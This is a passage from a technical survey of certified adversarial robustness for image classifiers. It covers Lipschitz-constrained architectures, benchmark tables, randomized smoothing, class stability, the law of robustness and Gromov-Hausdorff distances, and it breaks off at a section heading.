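Early attempts to train with small layer bounds gave disappointing certificates. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, traced the problem to the functions that such networks can represent. Their example is the absolute value, which a small network can compute as

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

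The function is 1-Lipschitz, but the product of its layers' bounds is 2. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a layer's bound is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. The first layer produces $x$ and $-x$, so its bound is 1. The second layer adds two numbers, so its bound is 2.

Huster and colleagues prove a limit on any function computed by a ReLU network with a product bound of $k$. Along a line, the sizes of all the changes in its slope, plus the sizes of its slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most $2k$. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and no choice of weights can bring $k$ below 2. The function $\sin(x)$ is also 1-Lipschitz, but its slope never stops changing, so no finite $k$ is enough to approximate it closely along the whole line.

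They extend the result to $\ell_2$ bounds by falsely assuming that a matrix's $\ell_2$ norm never exceeds its $\ell_\infty$ norm. For example, the column $(1, -1)^\top$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.41 but an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1. Anil and colleagues later proved a version for $\ell_2$ without this assumption.

Huster and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST while penalising the product bound. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region. Strengthening it further reduced accuracy on unaltered digits and eventually stopped enlarging the region. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting.

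The data themselves allow much larger certificates. Huster and colleagues prove that if images from different classes are always more than $c$ apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ classifies every image correctly and withstands any perturbation smaller than $c/2$. Their function equals 1 at each image in one class and −1 at each image in the other, and its value shrinks steadily in magnitude to zero at distance $c/2$ from the image. The table gives the distance $c$ that separates 95% of images from the nearest image of a different class, followed by the radius $c/2$.

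| Norm | MNIST: distance | MNIST: radius | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 29.4 | 14.7 | 170.8 | 85.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | 4.06 | 2.03 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.196 |

For CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ radius is more than six times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. But the construction memorizes the images it is given. A new image more than $c/2$ from all of them gets a score of zero, and so no prediction, and Huster and colleagues expect the function to generalize poorly. The result shows that a small constant is compatible with these images, but it doesn't show that training can find a useful classifier with such a constant.

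### Sorting instead of switching off

Anil and colleagues use gradients to explain why ReLU fails. Training computes a network's slope by passing a gradient backwards through the layers. A 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or shorten the gradient but not lengthen it, so the network can have slope 1 only if every layer preserves the gradient's length. A ReLU neuron that is off passes back no gradient. They prove that if a network with $\ell_2$-constrained weights and activations like ReLU has slope 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear.

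Their replacement, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length, but it is still nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, since it outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair. MaxMin can represent the absolute value with a product bound of 1:

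1. The first layer turns $x$ into $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$. Its weights have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.

2. MaxMin sorts these into $|x|/\sqrt{2}$ and $-|x|/\sqrt{2}$.

3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $|x|$. Its weights also have a norm of 1.

Anil and colleagues trained networks to fit a cone of slope 1 in 512 dimensions, where a perfect fit scores 1. Three-layer networks scored 0.46 with ReLU, 0.72 with MaxMin and 1.00 when each layer sorted all its values together. ReLU also fell short on real data. The researchers allowed MNIST networks a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the steepest slope they found in the ReLU network was closer to 8. Up to about 10% of its neurons were always on, so they acted linearly.

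Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with weights constrained mainly in the $\ell_\infty$ norm can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. They left open whether the same holds under the $\ell_2$ constraint that designers usually prefer.

The limitation that Huster and colleagues found applies to plain chains of ReLU layers, and subtracting from the input avoids it. For example, with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the gradient-flow layer computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-|x|$. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function. For functions with several outputs, the general question is still open.

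### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

Dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions. Béthune and colleagues therefore disagree, for classification, with Huster and colleagues, who suspected that Lipschitz-based methods might be too limited for complicated problems. As a practical test, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network had to learn an extremely irregular boundary, which the constraint evidently does not prevent.

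Rescaling a network doesn't enlarge its certified radii. A 1-Lipschitz network can have any decision boundary, but it can have large margins only at data points far from the boundary.

Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss. Suppose there are two classes and an image is correctly classified with a margin of 0.2, just enough to certify a radius of 36/255. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 55%, so the cross-entropy loss remains high. An ordinary network could lower it by enlarging all its logits, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. If the loss first multiplies the logits by a temperature of 50, the probability rises to 99.995% and training can concentrate on images that are still misclassified.

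With a very low temperature, training instead maximises the average margin, even if some images end up on the wrong side of the boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes don't overlap. With suitable loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adjusting these settings to raise accuracy on unaltered images lowers robustness.

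In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks with several fixed Lipschitz constants. Consistent with this explanation, the network with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than the one with a constant of 32. Allowing a constant of 32 during training has the same effect as multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's logits by 32 in the loss. The scale has to be right during training, because rescaling the logits afterwards would not improve accuracy.

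### Certified accuracy since 2021

The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Lai and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues. All radii are in the $\ell_2$ norm, and clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images. Almost-orthogonal layers rescale their weights by an easily computed upper bound on the norm. LiResNet is a residual network whose training penalises the layers' Lipschitz constants. The models in the last two rows were also trained on images from a generative model.

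| Network | Year | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers | 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient-flow layers | 2022 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Almost-orthogonal layers | 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
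| BRONet, with generated images | 2025 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy has improved steadily at the smallest radius but not at the largest. Among networks trained without generated images, the 2022 network with almost-orthogonal layers still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, although its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. With generated images, LipNeXt improves on BRONet by 5.5 points in clean accuracy but only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at 108/255.

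Much of the improvement comes from data. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, more than the 10.4 points that separate the original BRONet from the 2021 Cayley network. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains from data soon require very large training sets. The choice of layer matters less. When Lai and colleagues tried seven types of layer in similar networks with the same loss and data, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

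On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain at radius 1 is substantial. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues report an improvement of about 3 points, but that is over the BRONet trained without generated images. LipNeXt, also trained without them, is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with them, and LipNeXt has two billion parameters to BRONet's 86 million. Even a radius of 1 is small for images of this size. If every one of an image's 150,528 numbers changes by the same amount, a radius of 1 covers a change of only about two thirds of a step in an 8-bit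 file.

### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same radius

Certified accuracy can be low because a network is vulnerable or because the proof is loose. Lai and colleagues partly separated these possibilities by attacking a smaller BRONet with AutoAttack at the radii they had certified.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
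| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, and the gap between them widens from 6 to 22 points as the radius grows. One reason is that the certificate assumes the margin falls at the fastest rate the Lipschitz constant allows, all the way to the decision boundary.

The strongest empirical defences use adversarial training, and their advantage is clearest under the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. At this budget, the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracy that Lai and colleagues list is 35.3%. One of the networks that reached 35.3% used interval bound propagation, a method that trains on upper and lower limits for every neuron's value. That network kept 35.4% accuracy under attack, so loose proofs explain almost none of the gap of about 40 points.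 The gap comes from training the network to be easy to certify, which left it with only 48.9% accuracy on clean images.

The larger BRONet does even worse at this budget, with 21.0% accuracy under attack. Its designers built it for small $\ell_2$ perturbations, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows changes with a much larger $\ell_2$ norm. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, its accuracy under attack is 68.8%.

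### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a Lipschitz guarantee without constraining the network, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it alongside Lipschitz networks as the best current approach to $\ell_2$ certification. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. The noisy copies of two nearby images are distributed so similarly that the vote shares can't differ much, even if the underlying network is very unstable. If $p$ is a class's expected share of the vote and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. The certified radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are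 the shares of the top two classes. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 90% and 10%, this is 0.32. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network. The certifier has to estimate the shares from a sample, and an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate, whereas a correctly computed Lipschitz certificate is always valid. Hu and colleagues put the usual limit on this risk at 0.1%. Lowering it requires more samples, and certification already takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, compared with one for a 1-Lipschitz network.

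## Whether a classifier can be both accurate and stable

Networks with large certified radii have so far been less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. Better methods may close this gap, but accuracy and stability could conflict in principle. Whether they do depends partly on what it means for a classifier, rather than its logits, to be stable.

### The objection that classification is a jump

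Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, argue that the Lipschitz constant is the wrong measure of stability for classification. Because labels jump at the decision boundary, every classification of a connected region into two or more classes has an infinite Lipschitz constant and counts as equally unstable, even if nearly all inputs are far from the boundary.

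Leaving out a strip around the jump makes the Lipschitz constant finite but arbitrary. Liu and Hansen take the numbers from −1 to 1, remove those between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and label the negative numbers 0 and the positive ones 1. The constant is then $1/(2\varepsilon)$, or 50 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Changing the labels to 0 and 1000 raises it to 50,000, although the task is the same. Both constants grow without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks when new data fill the gap between the classes.

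The objection applies to labels but not to the logits that certificates use. For example, the score $x$ has a slope of 1, and its sign separates negative from positive numbers. Liu and Hansen themselves prove this more generally by defining a score for each class. The score is the distance from the input to the nearest differently labelled point if the input belongs to that class, and zero otherwise. The highest score gives the correct label at every input that isn't on a boundary, and the scores together have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

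The Lipschitz constant becomes large only if the scores closely match the labels. Suppose the scores for two classes are (1, 0) up to a distance $\varepsilon$ before the boundary and (0, 1) from a distance $\varepsilon$ after it. Their $\ell_2$ constant must be at least $\sqrt{2}/(2\varepsilon)$, or about 71 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, although outside the strip between these distances they give the same predictions as the distance scores. Liu and Hansen note that ordinary training rewards scores that match the labels, so it usually doesn't produce the distance scores.

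### Class stability

Their alternative measures the classification directly. Let $f$ assign labels to a bounded region $M$, and give every point outside $M$ an extra label of its own. The distance from $x$ to the nearest differently labelled point, and the class stability of $f$, are

$$h(x) = \inf\{\|x - z\|_p : f(z) \ne f(x)\}, \qquad S(f) = \int_M h(x)\,dx.$$

On the interval from −1 to 1, each label covers one or more stripes. Within a stripe of width $w$, the distance $h$ rises from 0 at one edge to $w/2$ in the middle and falls back to 0 at the other edge. The area of this triangle is $w^2/4$, and the class stability is the sum of these areas.

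| Labels on [−1, 1] | Stripe widths | Class stability |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 2 | 1 |
| One step at 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 |
| One step at −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 5/8 |
| $2n$ equal alternating stripes | $1/n$ each | $1/(2n)$ |

Liu and Hansen report 1 and 5/4 for the two single steps because their calculation leaves out the outer boundary that their definition includes. Including the boundary would not change the ranking. Changing the labels from 0 and 1 to 0 and 1000 does not change the measure, so it avoids the problem with the Lipschitz constant.

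However, mislabelling single points can greatly reduce class stability. If a step at 0 also has the wrong label at −0.5 and 0.5, its class stability falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Liu and Hansen therefore define a second version, $T(f)$, which ignores differently labelled sets of zero volume and is still 1/2 here. The distinction matters little for a network with continuous logits. A logit that is strictly the highest at one input is also the highest throughout a small ball around it, so errors can occur at isolated points only where logits tie.

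### Two existence theorems

Liu and Hansen's first theorem concerns inputs that are not too close to a boundary. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some network $\Psi$ with one hidden layer satisfies

$$\arg\max_i \Psi_i(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in M \text{ with } h(x) > \varepsilon.$$

The proof uses the distance scores, which are continuous. A sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded closed region as closely as desired, so there is a network whose outputs are all within $\varepsilon/2$ of the distance scores. If $h(x) > \varepsilon$, the output for the correct class is above $\varepsilon/2$ and every other output is below $\varepsilon/2$, so the prediction is correct. A network with a fixed width also works if it has enough layers. For images of 784 pixels in ten classes, a width of 796 is enough.

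Such a network is both accurate and stable. If an input is at distance $r$ from the nearest boundary of $f$, any perturbation smaller than $r - \varepsilon$ keeps it more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, where the network is still correct.

The second theorem covers the whole region. For any $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2 > 0$, some network $\psi$, with predicted labels $\hat f$, satisfies

$$T(\hat f) \ge T(f) - \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{volume}\{x \in M : \hat f(x) \ne f(x)\} < \varepsilon_2.$$

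The network can also match $f$ exactly at any finite list of points at a positive distance from the boundary. It is thus almost as stable as the true classification and wrong only on a set of very small volume.

Both proofs build a function from the true class of every possible input, which nobody knows for photographs. Huster and colleagues built a similar function from training images alone, but it gave no prediction for most new images. The theorems also don't limit the size of the network or give a method for training it.

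### What the average leaves out

Class stability is an average over the whole volume of the space of possible images, and real images occupy a tiny part of it. In one dimension, a step at −0.9 has a class stability of 0.905, compared with 0.5 for a step at 0. But if all the data lie at −0.91 and −0.89, every data point is only 0.01 from the boundary at −0.9.

The outer boundary also limits class stability in high dimensions. A random point in the cube of all 784-pixel grey images is on average $1/(2 \times 785)$, or about 0.0006, from the nearest face, which is about a sixth of one step in an 8-bit image file. Everything outside the cube counts as another class, so no classifier of the whole cube can have a class stability above this average, even if it gives every image the same label.

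In their experiments, Liu and Hansen attack four networks trained on MNIST and average the size of the smallest successful perturbation found for each image. They average over data instead of volume, and the result overestimates the true distances whenever the attacks miss a closer adversarial example. VGG16, a deep convolutional network, had the highest average.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, build the average over data into the definition. Their class stability is the expected value of $h(x)$ for a random input from the data distribution, and only points inside the input region count as differently labelled. For two classes separated by the sign of a score $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, they also show that

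$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)] \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}|g(x)|}{L}.$$

This is the margin guarantee averaged over inputs, and rescaling $g$ does not affect it.

Even this version, like average sensitivity, can't certify an individual prediction. The average distance to the boundary is 1 if every image is at distance 1, but also if 90% are at distance 1.1 and 10% at distance 0.1. High class stability, like a low Lipschitz constant, is informative only alongside accuracy.

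### When a fixed architecture is too small

Stable and accurate networks may exist and yet be missing from the set that training searches. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove this for a family of artificial tasks. In a simple case, the correct label depends only on the first input number $x_1$, and alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that become narrower towards zero:

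$$\left[\tfrac12, 1\right), \quad \left[\tfrac13, \tfrac12\right), \quad \left[\tfrac14, \tfrac13\right), \quad \ldots$$

Each data point lies inside one of the stripes, and its second number $x_2$ is 0 if the label is 0 and a tiny $\delta$ if the label is 1. A small network can use this shortcut to classify every point correctly by computing $x_2/\delta$. It will also do well on test data with the same shortcut, but changing $x_2$ by $\delta$ reverses its answer.

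A stable network has to use $x_1$ instead, which takes more neurons as the data cover more stripes. With $x_2$ fixed, the graph of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons has at most 11 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the threshold between the labels at most once, so the network can separate at most 12 alternating stripes. If the data cover many more than 12, no choice of weights can make this network both accurate and stable.

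The general theorem covers ReLU networks with hidden layers of fixed sizes $N_1, \ldots, N_{L-1}$. Suppose there are $r$ training points and $s$ test points, drawn independently, with

$$r + s \ge C \max\left\{\gamma^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\big[(N_1 + 1)\cdots(N_{L-1} + 1)\big]^{3/2}\right\},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability above $1 - \gamma$, three things are true:

- Some network with these layer sizes classifies every training and test point correctly.
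- For every network with these layer sizes, a single perturbation of at most two input numbers causes errors on at least $q$ of the points. For any size of perturbation, however small, there are data distributions for which this happens.
- Another network is correct at every point and everywhere within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of $(C\max(r,s)/\gamma)^{-4}$ from it.

Adversarial training can't solve the problem, because no network with those layer sizes is both accurate and stable. Bastounis and colleagues describe the result as a failure of current methods to find stable networks that exist, but the stable network has a different architecture from the one chosen. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer enlarges the architecture as the data grow.

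The theorem's bounds are also far from practical. If $C = 1$, for illustration, and the network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the theorem requires about 1.03 million data points to guarantee a single error. It requires about a billion to guarantee 100 errors, which is an error rate of one in ten million. With ten such layers, even one guaranteed error requires about $10^{30}$ points. With a million training points and $\gamma = 0.1$, the third part of the theorem guarantees stability only within a distance of about $10^{-28}$, whereas one step in an 8-bit image file is 0.004.

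Real photographs also seem to lack the ever finer stripes, since the measured distances between classes are several times the usual perturbation budget. The shortcut is the more realistic part of the construction. A network can be accurate on test data and still easy to attack if it relies on a faint feature because that feature predicts the label well.

The narrow stripes contribute little to class stability. In one dimension, this infinite sequence of stripes has a class stability of 0.072, and 86% of that comes from the widest stripe. Four equal stripes on the same interval have a class stability of 0.063, so by this measure the infinite sequence is more stable.

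Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, for some training sets, a network that fits the labels exists, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute its outputs on those training points with a probability of success above 1/2. The algorithm can read the data to any precision it chooses, but never exactly. At finite precision it can't distinguish a tiny $\delta$ from zero, and if $\delta$ is zero, the shortcut disappears and no network of that size fits the labels. Image files store exact numbers in steps of 1/255, so this obstacle doesn't arise for them in the same form.

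### The law of robustness

The stripes show that a network can be too small to be stable, but they are an artificial case. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimate the size needed for stability on a much broader class of data. They prove that fitting $n$ noisy data points in $d$ dimensions smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, whereas fitting $n$ points without requiring smoothness usually takes about $n$.

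Their setting is regression, where a function $f$ with $p$ parameters predicts a number $y$ between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the part of the variance of $y$ that the input cannot explain. If the average squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, then with high probability

$$L \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $L$ is the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of $f$ and the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Rescaling the output doesn't evade this bound, because the function has to match labels on a fixed scale.

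MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. Ignoring constants, a network with 60,000 parameters that fits noisy labels of this kind would need a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Lowering this bound to 1 would take about 47 million parameters.

The proof depends on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. On such data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value at nearly every random input:

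$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property with a moderate constant $c$. For $d = 784$ and $c = L = 1$, the probability that $f$ differs from its average by 1 or more is at most about $10^{-170}$. For $L = 28$, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative.

Bubeck and Sellke explain the argument with random labels of −1 and 1 and a function that has to match them exactly. Leaving out constants, it has four steps:

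1. Fix one function $f$ before drawing the data. Its average value is at least 1 away from either −1 or 1. By isoperimetry, the probability that $f$ takes that more distant value at a random input is at most $e^{-d/L^2}$.

2. About half of the $n$ points have that label. The points are independent, so the probability that $f$ fits all of them is at most $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

3. For a collection of $N$ such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. A fit is therefore unlikely unless $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

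4. A network with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding the parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite collection with $\ln N$ of roughly $p$. A fit therefore needs $p$ to be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

For approximate fits, the full proof replaces the exact match with a correlation. A function can have training error below $\sigma^2$ only if its values correlate with the label noise, and the values of a smooth function fixed in advance are very unlikely to correlate with it.

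About $nd$ parameters are also enough for some function to fit the training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point, using $d$ numbers for its position and one for its label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap. This construction shows that the bound is nearly the best possible, but because the function memorises the data, it doesn't show that a network of this size will classify new inputs well.

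Isoperimetry makes such a function poor at prediction when the data come from a single distribution like the sphere. A function with $L = 1$ then returns nearly the same number for almost all new inputs, even if it fits every training label. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions. If each class has its own distribution, a smooth function can take different values on different classes.

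### How far the assumptions hold

The law applies only to networks that fit noise. Without noise, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the ordinary test error of good models as the noise level, which would be a few per cent for MNIST. They also point out that stopping training before the network fits the noise could mean the law doesn't apply.

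The law puts a lower limit on a function's steepest slope, which may occur at inputs that attackers never reach. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law also applies to input changes measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, although they expect a similar law for $\ell_\infty$.

The value of $d$ is uncertain too, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST, which puts the required number of parameters at roughly 1 to 10 million. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

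For ImageNet they suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters, which is more than any robustly trained network had at the time and more than LipNeXt's two billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends heavily on the assumed dimension. One estimate they cite puts the dimension at about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) tests how much the law depends on isoperimetry by allowing distributions in which extreme values are more common. The original bound still holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of data points. For larger networks, the proved bound weakens to about $n\sqrt{d}/p$. This lowers the number of parameters needed for a Lipschitz constant near 1 from $nd$ to $n\sqrt{d}$, or from 47 million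 to 1.7 million for MNIST. Peter shows that for some distributions and very large networks, this weaker bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

Bubeck and Sellke also assume that the parameters are not extremely large, and they show that this assumption is necessary for three-layer networks. An earlier conjecture, limited to two-layer networks and Gaussian data, did not include it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for all continuous piecewise-linear activations, including ReLU.

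### From training data to new data

Security depends on how a network handles attacks on new inputs, but the law relates its size to its fit on the training data. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study it by defining the robust error at a point as the largest squared error within a distance $\rho$. If a function has training error $R$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, its robust training error is at most

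$$\left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2,$$

while its robust error on new data is at least the noise level $\sigma^2$. With $R = 0.01$, $L\rho = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, the robust error is at most 0.0225 on the training data and at least 0.04 on new data. A smooth function that fits noise therefore looks more robust in training than it is, because nothing can predict the noise in new labels.

More and colleagues then show that, for any data distribution, a function that fits noise needs an $L$ of order $n^{1/d}$, the same as in earlier work without perturbations. This is a very weak requirement in high dimensions. For MNIST, $60{,}000^{1/784}$ is only 1.01. When they restrict the analysis to functions with small robust error, the bound also depends on $\rho$. These results don't involve the number of parameters, so they leave open whether a larger network is more robust on new data.

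von Berg and colleagues bring network size back in and extend the law from regression to classification. They consider a finite family of two-class classifiers in which even the best has some error on new data. If a classifier's training error is lower than that best error by at least $\varepsilon$, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

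where $p \ge n$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and stands in for the number of parameters. The result assumes isoperimetry, a high dimension and some mild regularity. With $p$ close to $n$, the limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, and raising it to a constant takes about $nd$ parameters. For infinite families, they prove a similar law for the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

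They also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons until each fitted at least 99% of its training images. On CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances to the decision boundary and larger ratios of margin to Lipschitz constant. Both measures followed the same trend as test accuracy, while standard weight norms did not. These results agree with the law but are limited evidence for it, because test accuracy was only about 50% and the distances were again estimated from attacks.

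### Existence, size and training

A classifier can be both accurate and stable on any task whose classes are well separated, since Liu and Hansen's networks achieve both, but the network has to be large enough. Bastounis and colleagues show that a fixed architecture can be too small for both, however it is trained. For noisy data, the law of robustness suggests that the necessary size may be many times what accuracy alone requires. There is therefore little reason to expect a small network to be stable just because it fits its training data perfectly.

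None of these results shows that training will find a stable network once the architecture is large enough. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues of two simplified kinds of network. One kind became robust at about $nd$ parameters, but the other, whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, stayed fragile at every size. Size is thus at best a necessary condition, and the outcome also depends on the architecture and on which network training selects from the many that fit the data.

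### Robustness as distance to escape

The average distance to the decision boundary doesn't show how many inputs are close to it. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) uses the whole distribution of distances. It assigns each input $x$ an escape energy $\phi(x)$, the least energy needed to move it to the boundary along a permitted path. The escape set at budget $\delta$ contains every input with $\phi(x) \le \delta$, and the vulnerable mass $V(\delta)$ is the share of the data distribution in that set.

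If every path is allowed and the cost is the $\ell_2$ distance, $\phi(x)$ is simply the distance to the boundary. The average distance is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)] = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - V(\delta)\big)\,d\delta,$$

so it adds up the share of inputs that remain safe at every possible budget. An attacker has one particular budget, and $V(\delta)$ gives the share of inputs exposed at that budget. In the earlier example, where both classifiers had an average distance of 1, the vulnerable mass at a budget of 0.5 is 10% for one and zero for the other.

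The cost need not be a norm, or even the same in both directions. This suits cases such as malware, where adding code to a program may be easy but removing it may break the program. Huang also distinguishes between whether an escape exists and whether an attack can find it, since misleading gradients can prevent an attack from finding one that exists. The theory describes these quantities but gives no algorithm for computing them, and the distance to a real network's boundary is as hard to find as before.

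## The Gromov-Hausdorff distance as a measure of stability

The Lipschitz constant and the distance to the decision boundary both depend on how far individual inputs move. The Gromov-Hausdorff (GH) distance compares two whole spaces instead, and it is small when they have nearly the same shape, whatever their points represent. For neural networks, it could compare:

- the space of inputs with the outputs that a network produces from it
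- an original input with an attacked one, if each input is itself a shape, such as a laser scan
- two networks with each other

A guarantee for one of these comparisons doesn't carry over to the others.

### From the Hausdorff to the Gromov-Hausdorff distance

The Hausdorff distance between two sets in the same space is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. For the sets {0, 1, 10} and {0, 1, 12}, the distance is 2. Moving the second set 100 units to the right raises it to 102, although neither set has changed shape.

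The GH distance removes this dependence on position by comparing only the distances within each set. Adams, Albornoz and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov-Hausdorff Distances Between Quotient Metric Spaces*, give a definition based on correspondences. A correspondence $R$ is a collection of pairs $(x, y)$ in which every point of $X$ and every point of $Y$ appears at least once. A point can appear in several pairs, so the sets may differ in size. The distortion of $R$ is the largest amount by which the pairing changes a distance, and the GH distance is half the smallest possible distortion:

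$$\text{dis}(R) = \sup_{(x,y),(x',y') \in R} |d_X(x,x') - d_Y(y,y')|, \qquad d_{GH}(X,Y) = \frac12 \inf_R \text{dis}(R).$$

Pairing {0, 1, 10} with {100, 101, 112} in order turns the distances 1, 9 and 10 into 1, 11 and 12, so the distortion is 2. No other correspondence has a smaller distortion, because the sets' diameters (their largest internal distances) differ by 2. The GH distance is half this distortion, or 1.

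Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, note that the GH distance between two compact spaces is zero exactly when some one-to-one pairing preserves every distance. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space therefore doesn't change its GH distance to another. The GH distance is hard to compute or even to approximate. Two sets of 20 points have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ one-to-one pairings, and the definition also allows correspondences that are not one-to-one. The diameters of the two spaces give quick bounds, since the GH distance is at least half their difference and at most half the larger one. If one space is a single point, the GH distance is exactly half the diameter of the other.

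### Comparing a network's inputs with its outputs

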